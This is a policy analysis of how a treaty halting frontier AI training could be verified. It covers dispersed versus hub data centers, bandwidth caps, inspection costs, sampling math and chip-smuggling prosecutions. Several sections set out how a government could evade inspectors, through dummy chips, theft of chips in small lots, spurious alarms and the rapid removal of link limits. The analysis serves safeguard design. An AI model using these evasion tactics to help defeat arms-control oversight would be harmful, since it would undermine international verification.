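Developers now improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes more chip time than learning from them. Separate sites can generate the attempts almost independently. Each site needs a fairly recent copy of the model, often two to five updates old, and sends back only text.

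Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2 as the largest run of this kind across separate locations. The American company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating text did four times as much computation as those training the model. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Prime Intellect ran it in one place.

Dispersal is therefore a weaker barrier to improving an existing model than to training a new one. Even at frontier companies, much of the work may be easier to divide among sites than initial training is. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt run to go to two such tasks, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data. Under a halt that lets existing models keep running, every small site would legitimately hold a model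 that a government could try to improve.

### Campuses joined by private fiber

Large companies have started to link their data centers because one location often can't supply enough power. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join such clusters across regions. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Google are among the companies building interconnected gigawatt-scale data centers, which would allow one 10-gigawatt training run to use ten one-gigawatt sites.

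Smaller customers can now buy a similar arrangement. In October 2026 the American company WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centers that are 83 km apart but operate as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The link uses 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable leased without the equipment that sends light through it. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement by the supplier WEKA, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds.

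At that speed, two sites could exchange the 16-bit gradient of a trillion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second, so they could probably train it by conventional methods, without DiLoCo. Sites spread across a continent would still face longer signal delays and higher cable costs. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites measurements from rented machines on several continents, in which delays limited the benefit of adding sites and transfer fees could exceed the cost of the machines. A government using its own domestic cables would avoid the fees and most of the delay.

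### An example with 100 sites

Suppose a government seizes 100 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each and wants to train a trillion-parameter model. A run of 10^26 operations would cover about 17 trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, the size Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek v3, the run would take about 265,000 steps. The chips would need 3.8 seconds to compute each step.

In conventional training, a gradient with 16 bits per parameter is 2 terabytes, and each site sends about 4 terabytes at every step. With a low-communication method that uses 4 bits per parameter, each site sends about 1 terabyte of updates once every 100 steps. The table compares the two methods at 1 and 25 gigabits per second. The draft treaty counts linked servers as one cluster if their total bandwidth is above 25 gigabits per second.

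| | Conventional training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each site per exchange | 4 TB | 1 TB |
| Sent by all 100 sites per exchange | 400 TB | 100 TB |
| Computing time between exchanges | 3.8 seconds | 6.3 minutes |
| Exchange time at 1 Gb/s | 8.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Exchange time at 25 Gb/s | 21 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| Whole run at 1 Gb/s | 270 years | 8 months |
| Whole run at 25 Gb/s | 11 years | 12 days |

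The low-communication column assumes that sites keep computing during an exchange. At 25 gigabits per second, each exchange finishes before the next is due, so the sites complete the run in the same 12 days as a hub. If the 2.5-fold loss for 100 sites is right, training an equally good model across them would take 28 days, compared with 36 days to truck the racks to a prepared hall and train it there.

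With good links, moving the chips would therefore save no time on a run of this size. Moving them would be faster for runs that take more than about 16 days at a hub, because the time lost by training across separate sites grows with the length of the run, while the time needed to reassemble the chips does not. No published experiment has combined so many sites this large, so the 28-day estimate could be much too high or much too low.

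### Limits on links between sites

A dispersed layout therefore needs a minimum distance between sites and limits on the links connecting them. Each site should have enough bandwidth to serve users, but too little to train efficiently with other sites. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits one of the more promising ways to rule out large training runs. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. They also think inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not to the operator's code. Owners could keep their software and their customers' data private.

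Training a model across sites takes far more bandwidth than running one, at least for text. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, again assuming half of peak speed, could therefore process at most about 5 million tokens per second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 160 megabits per second. The low-communication training run in the example needs about 21 gigabits per second from every site, or 130 times as much.

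A limit of 200 megabits per second would leave room for text services and stretch the example run to more than three years, even without counting any loss of quality. Sites that handle images or video would need more, and a treaty could assign that work to the hubs. A limit of 25 gigabits per second would be far too loose. The draft treaty would still forbid the run under a separate rule that counts chips sharing a job as one cluster, whatever network connects them, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating. Because training methods keep needing less bandwidth, any limit should have a wide safety margin and a review date.

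After a seizure, the government could remove the limits, and how long that took would depend on the cable already in the ground. If dark fiber ran to every site, technicians could install faster equipment at both ends, probably in less time than it takes to move and reinstall 550 racks. If a site had only a slow connection, the government would have to lay new cable. Unused fiber is therefore a loophole, like an empty hall with power and cooling, and inspectors should count it. A rule that only capped traffic would help detect secret cooperation but would do little to delay an open breakout.

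The hub layout needs similar rules if the agreement is meant to limit the size of a training run. Ten hubs joined by fast fiber could act as a single cluster and finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 28 hours instead of 12 days. But with only ten sites, inspectors would have far fewer connections to check, and they would have little reason to allow fast links between hubs for the approved training runs.

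Link limits would be less effective against reinforcement learning. A site with a 200-megabit-per-second connection could download a fresh copy of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in about 11 hours. That would slow training considerably but not stop it, and smaller models would be slowed less. To detect this training, inspectors would have to check what the chips at each site were computing.

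## Inspection records and the cost of each added site

Nobody has yet paid inspectors to check what the chips in AI data centers are computing. The closest record comes from the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

### What nuclear inspections cost

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on field verification, Nuclear Engineering International reports. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification.

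Published counts of the places under inspection differ by almost a factor of two because they cover different things. Scher and colleagues give a little over 700, while the IAEA gives over 1,300 for 2024. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) lists 717 facilities, such as reactors and fuel plants, and 607 areas containing "locations outside facilities", for a total of 1,324. These locations are typically hospitals, universities and similar places with small amounts of nuclear material.

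The IAEA spent €163.1 million on safeguards in 2019, including €20.2 million from voluntary contributions. That is €123,000 per location, or €227,000 per facility if the total is divided among facilities alone. The second figure is the better guide to the cost of safeguarding a facility, because fewer than 5% of inspections took place at locations outside facilities. Dividing the IAEA's estimated cost for each country by the number of locations there shows that the cost per location varies widely.

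| Country (2019) | Facilities and other locations | Inspections | Regular budget cost | Cost per location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 56 | 20 | €0.9 million | €17,000 |
| Germany | 148 | 168 | €6.3 million | €42,000 |
| Japan | 323 | 279 | €20.3 million | €63,000 |
| South Korea | 48 | 59 | €4.9 million | €102,000 |
| Canada | 41 | 246 | €11.9 million | €289,000 |
| Iran | 22 | 432 | €18.2 million | €826,000 |

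A location in Iran cost almost fifty times as much as one in Italy, mostly because inspectors went there far more often. They made 253 inspections at Iran's three enrichment plants, or one every four or five days at each plant. In the countries where the IAEA was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, inspectors made only 66 inspections at 502 locations outside facilities.

A chip inspectorate would have to decide which of these a small site resembles. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^24 operations in twelve days, so under the draft treaty it looks more like an enrichment plant than a hospital. The same site would need three years to complete a run of 10^26, so inspectors could treat it much more lightly under an agreement that covered only runs that large.

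Staff account for 71% of the IAEA's safeguards spending, equipment for 6% and travel for 5%. In 2019, fares and other travel expenses made up about €2,800 of the €55,000 spent per field verification. Moving the sites further apart would therefore add little to an inspectorate's costs, apart from the staff time spent travelling. Adding sites costs much more because each visit takes staff time.

The countries with the most AI chips have little experience of hosting nuclear inspectors. In 2019 the United States listed 273 facilities as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA selected one. China listed 26, and the IAEA selected three. A thousand supervised sites in either country would be far more than its government has accepted for nuclear material.

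Funding may not grow with the work either. Member states kept the IAEA's 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no adjustment for inflation, although the IAEA expects its responsibilities to grow. If governments funded a chip inspectorate the same way, it would have to visit existing sites less often whenever a new one was added.

### Chemical plants, missiles and guarded vaults

The Chemical Weapons Convention opens about 5,000 industrial plants to inspection. Before the pandemic, its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, so an average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years. That may be enough for plants that mostly make ordinary products, but it would be useless against a site that could break the rules in twelve days.

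New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side only 18 inspections a year. That was enough partly because each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with a unique identifier for each, and inspectors could arrive at short notice and compare the list with what they found. A chip register with serial numbers would work similarly. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty stayed in force until February 2026.

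Under an earlier treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors worked outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia to check what left through its gate. With teams of that size, ten hubs would need 300 people and a thousand small sites would need 30,000.

The United States has also consolidated nuclear material, partly to reduce security costs. It removed the material that needed the heaviest protection from Sandia National Laboratories in 2008 and from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2012. A guard force must be able to defeat a team of attackers whether the vault holds enough material for one bomb or fifty, so much of the security cost depends on the number of vaults. A $33 million chip site needs lighter protection than a plutonium vault, but it still needs somebody to respond to alarms at night.

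### What each site would need

The cameras, meters and reruns in Article VII of the draft treaty and the access controls in *A system overview* would require roughly the following at each site.

| What inspectors would cover | One dispersed site | One hub | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks to seal and film | 5 or 6 | About 550 | Chips |
| Trays to count, with 2% spares | About 100 | About 10,000 | Chips |
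| Power supply to meter | One | One, much larger | Sites |
| Outside network links to tap and limit | One or two | Several | Sites |
| Trusted computers for reruns | At least one | Several | Partly sites |
| Locked room for the instruments | One | One | Sites |

Even a small site has a minimum cost because inspectors need to rerun jobs on chips that the operator can't tamper with, and a large model needs several of these chips. If eight B300s are enough, they cost $336,000 at $42,000 each. They add 2% to the number of chips at a dispersed site but only 0.02% at a hub.

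Inspectors could avoid buying a thousand such machines by sending encrypted records of the jobs to one central cluster. Operators would then have to let their customers' data, and perhaps the model, leave the site, which the design in *A system overview* is meant to avoid. Inspectors could keep the data on site by driving a mobile unit from site to site, but they would check each site less often.

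Some equipment has to be in place before the first visit is useful. If nobody has sealed the racks or recorded the serial numbers, an inspector who finds 395 chips can't tell whether they are the same 395 as last time. Preparing a thousand sites would take much longer than preparing ten, even if the total number of chips was the same. If one team needed three working days per site, 20 teams would take about seven months to prepare the thousand sites, but the draft treaty allows 120 days for the register.

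### How many visits are enough

Inspectors don't have to check everything. The IAEA itself inspected about 600 of its 1,324 locations in 2019. To decide how many items to check, its planners use an approximation:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items, b is the accepted chance of missing all of them, and n is the number to check. If inspectors pick n of the N items at random, each falsified item has a 1 − n/N chance of going unchecked, so the chance of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

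With b at 5%, which means 95% confidence of finding at least one falsified item, the results for the example country are as follows.

| Breach | Items (N) | Falsified (d) | Checks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispersed site trains a prohibited model | 1,000 sites | 1 | 950 visits |
| The government secretly empties ten sites | 1,000 sites | 10 | 260 visits |
| The government secretly empties a hundred sites | 1,000 sites | 100 | 30 visits |
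| Ten chips disappear from a site with 1,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 10 | 260 chips |
| 1% of the chips disappear, spread over the whole country | 395,000 chips | 3,950 | 300 chips |

The number of checks likely to detect a small theft is about three divided by the stolen share, so a loss of 1% takes about 300 checks however large the stock is. This works against a government that steals a few chips from every site in the hope that nobody will notice, because a full count at any one site would reveal the theft.

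Sampling also works well against the breach that dispersal is meant to slow down. A government that wants as many chips as one hub holds would have to empty a hundred sites, and 30 visits would probably expose it. But sampling is nearly useless against a single site that cheats alone. Hubs avoid this problem because inspectors can visit all ten of them, or live there.

These figures all assume that the breach is still visible when inspectors arrive. An empty rack stays empty until someone refills it, but chips look the same after a training run as they did before. To catch a twelve-day run by visits alone, inspectors would have to make all 950 visits every twelve days. A field verification took about 4.4 inspector-days in 2019, including travel and rest, so around 350 inspectors would have to be in the field at all times, compared with the roughly 275 that the IAEA regularly deploys worldwide.

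Thefts allow more time. If inspectors made 1,000 random visits a year, they would complete 30 in eleven days. The middle estimate for a prepared hall is 36 days from the decision to break out to the end of a run of 10^26 operations, so the other parties would have about 25 days left to act. At 30 visits a month, they might have less than a week.

The IAEA's inspection schedule for nuclear material would be too slow for AI chips. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2026). That is longer than the 24 days that dispersal adds if a hall is ready, and more than twice as long as a seized hub needs for a run of 10^26 operations.

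The formula has other assumptions that a government could attack:

- The inspectors choose at random, and the operator doesn't learn of a visit in time to prepare for it.
- The register is complete. Chips that nobody declared are not in the sample at all.
- Inspectors recognise a falsified item when they see it. If dummy chips fooled them half the time, they would need twice as many visits to catch a theft from a hundred sites. With a single cheating site, even visiting all 1,000 would give only an even chance.
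- Sites can't lend each other chips. Inspectors could test this by visiting several neighbouring sites on the same day.

Inspectors also need access to the sites. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). According to the EU (2026), it had already been unable to reach any conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. A refusal to admit inspectors is itself a warning, and the other parties to a chip agreement would probably have to treat it as a seizure, though they still wouldn't know where the chips were.

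### What the two layouts would cost

A simple model divides the yearly cost of supervision into a part that depends on the number of sites and a part that depends on the number of chips:

Yearly cost = sites × fixed cost per site + chips × cost per chip

The inputs below use an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro and spread the cost of equipment over five years. Most come from dividing the IAEA's 2019 spending by its number of visits or staff.

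- A visit costs $64,000. This is the IAEA's total spending per field verification, so it includes planning, analysis and headquarters staff.
- A post with one inspector present day and night costs $1.09 million a year, since it takes about five people to fill. The IAEA spent about $218,000 for each person who worked on safeguards.
- Basic equipment costs $80,000 a year for each site. This would pay for eight B300s for reruns, plus about $64,000 over the five years for taps, meters and a secure room.
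- Supervision hardware costs $167 a year for each chip. This comes from the upper end of Kokotajlo's estimate that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a data center.

The equipment figure and the number of people per post are assumptions. The total counts some costs twice, because the IAEA's spending per visit already includes its cameras and seals. The last column compares the total with the example country's capital cost of $33 billion, or $6.6 billion a year over five years.

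| Layout and supervision | Visits a year | Resident inspectors | Fixed cost per site | Total a year | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hubs, two posts each, monthly visits | 120 | 100 | $3.0 million | $96 million | 1.5% |
| 1,000 small sites, 30 random visits a month | 360 | None | $103,000 | $169 million | 2.6% |
| 1,000 small sites, one visit each | 1,000 | None | $144,000 | $210 million | 3.2% |
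| 1,000 small sites, monthly visits | 12,000 | None | $848,000 | $914 million | 14% |
| 1,000 small sites, one post and one visit each | 1,000 | 5,000 | $1.2 million | $1.3 billion | 20% |

The cost per chip adds $66 million to every row, so the difference between the layouts comes entirely from the cost of the sites. Dispersed supervision costs less than twice as much as hub supervision if instruments do most of the monitoring, and more than 13 times as much if every site needs an inspector at all hours. This staffing assumption affects the result far more than any other assumption in the model. Doubling the price of the basic equipment would add $80 million to the dispersed layout, while a permanent post at each site adds more than $1 billion.

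The assumed cost of a visit may be too high for small sites. In the countries where the IAEA had the most confidence, an inspection took less than two person-days on average at a location outside facilities and nearly 13 at a reprocessing plant, where workers separate plutonium from spent fuel. A site with six racks is closer to a location outside facilities than to a reprocessing plant. If a visit cost half as much, the option with one visit to each site would cost $178 million instead of $210 million.

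Intermediate layouts are much cheaper than full dispersal. A hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, with monthly visits and no resident staff, would cost about $150 million a year. A permanent post at each site would raise this to about $260 million. A government that seized the chips would still have to combine ten sites to match one hub.

Staff could be harder to find than money. Keeping resident inspectors at the small sites would take 5,000 inspectors for one country, and inspecting each site monthly would require four times as many visits as the IAEA makes worldwide. The example country has only about 2% of the world's AI chips. If every country dispersed its chips the same way, there would be about 50,000 small sites, compared with 500 hubs if every country consolidated. An inspectorate perhaps several times the size of the IAEA's safeguards department could manage 500 hubs,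 but with 50,000 sites it would have good reason to invoke the draft treaty's clause against too many locations.

Every dispersed option exceeds the extra 45% that Gan's model would justify for a 122-day delay. But the cheapest one adds only $73 million a year, about 1% of what the chips and buildings cost. A government that refused to pay this would more likely be objecting to the inspectors than to the cost.

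### Remote data, cameras and robots

The IAEA already replaces some visits with instruments. At the end of 2019 it was collecting 1,708 streams of data remotely from 140 facilities, including 775 from cameras and other surveillance systems and 559 from electronic seals. The volume of data had almost tripled since 2015. According to the IAEA, remote collection saves inspectors the trip to retrieve recordings and gives early warning that a system is starting to fail.

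If permanent meters and taps monitored every site continuously, inspectors would no longer need 950 visits to find the one site training a prohibited model. They would still need visits to check that the instruments were accurate. To misuse a site, a government would have to falsify its readings without leaving traces that an inspector would find later. It would have to do this at a hundred sites to match the computing power of one hub.

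If a thousand dispersed sites each sent about 12 data streams, the IAEA's average for a connected facility, they would send 12,000 in total, seven times as many as the IAEA received in 2019. Software could read most of them, but if each site had one false alarm a year, from a power cut or a failed camera, someone would have to investigate almost three a day. A resident inspector at a hub can walk over and look, while a team might take twelve hours to reach a small site. A government could also trigger harmless alarms at small sites for months until the response became slow and routine.

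Cameras suit small sites better than robots do. The thousand sites and the ten hubs have the same number of racks, so with one camera per rack, either arrangement would need about 5,500 cameras, roughly four times as many as the IAEA operates. Putting cameras only on the exits would be cheaper for hubs but less reliable, because trays are light and a busy building has many legitimate deliveries.

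The IAEA has hired a contractor to develop a robotic boat that would check spent fuel in storage ponds, and it has approved a laser system for checking casks in dry storage. A similar machine could patrol a hub and read the labels on all 9,875 trays. At a dispersed site, it would have only 99 trays to read and would be idle for most of the day, and a thousand sites would mean maintaining a thousand machines. Portable equipment may suit small sites better. In 2019 the IAEA estimated that a new inspection kit had cut measurement time on a typical day in the field by 80%.

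Better instruments would still help the dispersed layout more, because they would replace its largest expense, the staff. If remote monitoring could replace the permanent post at every small site, it would save about $1.1 billion a year in the example. Removing the resident inspectors from the hubs would save only $22 million, and the other parties would probably prefer to keep them, because the forced removal of an inspector can't be mistaken for an equipment failure, as the loss of a camera feed can.

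### The risks of admitting inspectors

Each additional site also gives foreigners another point of access. A small site that serves users holds the same model file as a hub. A spy among the inspectors would need access to only one of the thousand sites, so the operator would have to protect all of them to the same standard. If each small site had a permanent post, the host would also have to accept 5,000 resident inspectors instead of 100.

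Dispersal lets a government separate its sensitive work from the rest. At a hub, inspectors may work near military and commercial jobs that share a hall. A country with a thousand sites could put its sensitive work in twenty of them and negotiate stricter rules of access there. Its rivals would then worry most about those twenty sites, which together would hold enough chips to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

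More sites also mean more places that inspectors might be unable to reach safely. According to the EU, the IAEA could not verify some of the material Ukraine had previously declared, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. In a war, a country with a thousand sites would probably have some near the fighting, and it could cite the danger to keep inspectors away from other sites.

The host will fear that a sealed instrument box connected to its network is copying secrets, while the inspectorate will fear that the host has altered it. One solution is to let the host take apart a random sample of the boxes. By the same sampling formula, if a rival had rigged 100 of the thousand boxes, the host would have to open about 30 to be 95% sure of finding a rigged one. If only one were rigged, the host would have to open 950.

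## Criminal cases and the theft of chips in small lots

The best record of AI chips going missing comes from smuggling into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022, and smugglers have probably brought in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents since then. Most of those chips disappeared after a sale, in chains of resellers where few people checked on them. A supervised site would have instruments, inspectors and a register of serial numbers, so the smuggling record mainly shows what happens without these safeguards.

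### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow.

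Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. For the first, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Simulations with random values for each uncertain input gave a median of 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The published figure is an average that gives more weight to the first. Averaging also narrows the range, so the result may look more precise than the evidence justifies.

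The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). The documented smuggling, which doesn't depend on that assumption, comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents in roughly 157,000 chips, though most of it is still only alleged. Epoch AI ties only one quantity on its list to a plea agreement, and those 1,776 chips make up less than 1% of the total.

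Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

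If supervised sites leaked 3% of their chips, the example country would lose 30,000 H100-equivalents. In one cluster, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days. Across Epoch AI's range, the run would take about 16 to 88 days. Supervision that did no better than the export rules would therefore fail whether the chips were dispersed or consolidated.

### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

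The table lists five criminal cases and one investigation.

| Case | Chips in question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | The owner and the company have pleaded guilty |
| Supermicro servers, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Charges only |
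| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | One order above $100 million | Charges only |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers with B300 chips | Charges against nine people |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips | No public charges |

The Texas case is the best established. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* dates the offences from October 2024 to May 2025, when authorities arrested Hao Global's owner, Alan Hsu. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty that October. More than $50 million was transferred from China to what the local US attorney, quoted by KEDT (2025), called a shell company with virtually no assets. At about $31,000 per H100, $160 million would buy around 5,000 chips, but the plea agreement supports only 1,776 reaching China. Authorities may have stopped many of the others, since they seized more than $50 million worth in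 the wider investigation. Prosecutors also charged two other men, but the record included no guilty plea or conviction for either when the Justice Department updated its account in January 2026.

The New York case is far larger and less settled. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's conversion for the whole case, the $510 million worth equals about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of a hub. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the start of the alleged scheme around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges.

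*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. If each server was supposed to hold eight chips, the count covered almost 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the staff saw non-working dummies and that the real servers were already in China. In December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded preparations for the same deception in a second check, by Commerce Department inspectors, and prosecutors now rely on the footage.

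One of the men in the footage, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a former manager in Taiwan is at large. Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy, but no court has yet ruled on the charges against the other two. Supermicro is not a defendant.

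The California case took the longest to become public. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced the arrest on October 1, 2026. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024, so at least 21 months passed between the last of them and the arrest. The Daily Signal reports that the alleged conspiracy in the Georgia case began in May 2023.

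The Taiwanese charges concern a smaller quantity. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung traced 130 B300 servers and allege that 74 entered China. With eight chips each, those 74 servers hold about 1,500 H100-equivalents, as much as one and a half dispersed sites would hold.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company, differs in that the evidence is a gap between two counts. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing chips make up almost two-fifths of Epoch AI's documented total, although Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. American investigators began looking at the company in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings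 as of December 1, 2026.

### Large cases and small lots

Two of the twelve cases on Epoch AI's list account for about nine-tenths of the documented computing capacity.

| Chips per case | Cases | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 2 | 252,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 28,000 | 10% |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 3 | About 150 | 0.05% |

The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. On this evidence, a few large channels matter much more than many small thefts. But prosecutors and journalists have more reason to pursue a billion-dollar scheme than a suitcase of chips, so small lots are probably under-represented among these cases.

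Reports from inside China describe more trade in small quantities. Epoch AI cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 sellers, many with dozens of chips a month. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Some of these chips may have come from the large schemes, since a big shipment can reach its final users in small lots.

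A "case" can also consist of many transactions, as in Hao Global's, which took seven months. The large cases all involved a buyer who could place repeated orders under a plausible name. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same route in four federal cases since 2025. A treaty inspectorate would therefore learn more from tracking a single operator's total over time than from judging each transfer separately.

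### What carries over to supervised sites

In the export cases, the people holding the chips had paid for them and wanted them to go missing from the seller's records. Epoch AI notes that every known diversion case went through middlemen, and it estimates that they handle about 82% of all smuggled chips. Under a treaty, inspectors would check a site's operator for as long as it held the chips, and a chip sold to a middleman would be missing at the next count. The 3% leakage rate is therefore likely an overestimate for supervised sites, at least if the host government wants the rules to work.

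The comparison is less reassuring if the host government itself diverts the chips. A smuggler has to deceive the local authorities, but a government controls the police, the customs service and perhaps the site's guards. No export case shows how well supervision works against such a government.

The inspection failures are more directly relevant to supervised sites. The Supermicro allegations illustrate that counting labels and boxes can't establish that the hardware works. Working AI chips can identify themselves cryptographically and run a test calculation, which a dummy can't do, so inspectors should count chips while they are switched on. The footage from December 2025 also supports the draft treaty's emphasis on permanent cameras, because it recorded what happened between visits.

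Comparing two independent records, an import total of 136,000 chips and a site count of 86,000, revealed the Megaspeed gap without anyone having to intercept a shipment. A treaty register would contain both kinds of record. The comparison should be easier within a treaty, where each chip has a declared address and an unexplained gap is itself a violation.

The delay before enforcement is the most worrying part of the record. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Late detection helps prosecutors, but the parties to a treaty need to act before a training run ends. The Texas scheme ran for seven months before an arrest, and the New York scheme ran for more than two years before charges. Even seven months is longer than the 116 days that 10,000 H100-equivalents need to finish a training run of 10^26 operations.

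Prices would also tempt people who work at the sites. A B300 tray with four chips costs about $168,000 at the prices given earlier, and Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A stolen tray might fetch $250,000 to $340,000, and probably more if a halt stopped the production of new chips. Dispersal increases the number of storerooms that hold such trays and the number of technicians with access to them, although each site holds fewer trays.

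### One percent from a thousand sites

A thief who took one B300 tray from each of the thousand small sites would have about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the country's chips. To get as many from a single hub, the thief would have to take a tenth of its chips.

| | From 1,000 dispersed sites | From one hub |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each site's chips | 1% | 10% |
| Trays removed per site | 1 | About 1,000 |
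| Weight removed per site | 29 kg | 29 tonnes |
| Separate thefts | 1,000 | One large theft or a long series |
| Time to 10^24 operations with the stolen chips | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Time to 10^26 operations with the stolen chips | 116 days | 116 days |

Either theft yields enough chips for a run that the draft treaty prohibits, once they are installed in a working cluster. If the notes to *Article V* are right, intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size. Ten hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each would be harder to find, and each could break the limit within two weeks.

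A thousand separate thefts also create a thousand opportunities for somebody to notice. If each theft has an independent chance p of exposure in time, the chance that k thefts all escape notice is:

(1 − p)^k

The table compares the thousand thefts with the theft of thirteen trays, which together hold the about 130 H100-equivalents needed to perform 10^24 operations in 90 days.

| Chance of noticing one theft | All 13 thefts escape notice | All 1,000 thefts escape notice |
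|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 25% | Effectively zero |
| 25% | 2% | Effectively zero |

Even mediocre supervision should expose an attempt to assemble a frontier-scale cluster from single trays, but it could easily miss the theft of thirteen trays. Small-lot diversion is therefore a serious threat to an agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations, and a much smaller threat to one that only restricts runs of 10^26. The Tampa prosecution on Epoch AI's list concerns 400 older A100 chips, which are equivalent to 126 H100s, or almost exactly thirteen trays.

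The thefts would not be independent if a government organised them. It could choose sites where it had replaced the guards, or order staff at every site to give the same false explanation. But one exposed theft would probably lead inspectors to count the chips at every site. Even if no theft had been exposed, a random check of 300 chips nationwide would probably reveal a 1% loss, according to the sampling calculation for visits.

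The hub is more vulnerable to slow theft than to a single large one. Guards at the gate are likely to notice 29 tonnes of trays leaving at once. An insider could instead take three trays a day for eleven months, and the daily repairs and deliveries in a hall with 9,875 trays could hide the thefts. But a permanent inspector can weigh what leaves the building and count the trays every week, which would cost far too much at a thousand sites.

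### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A cheaper way to protect small sites would be to check each chip's location remotely. In the best-known method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can't be more than 100 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, because nothing can make the signal travel faster. The test works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, so it depends on the security of the chip's cryptographic key.

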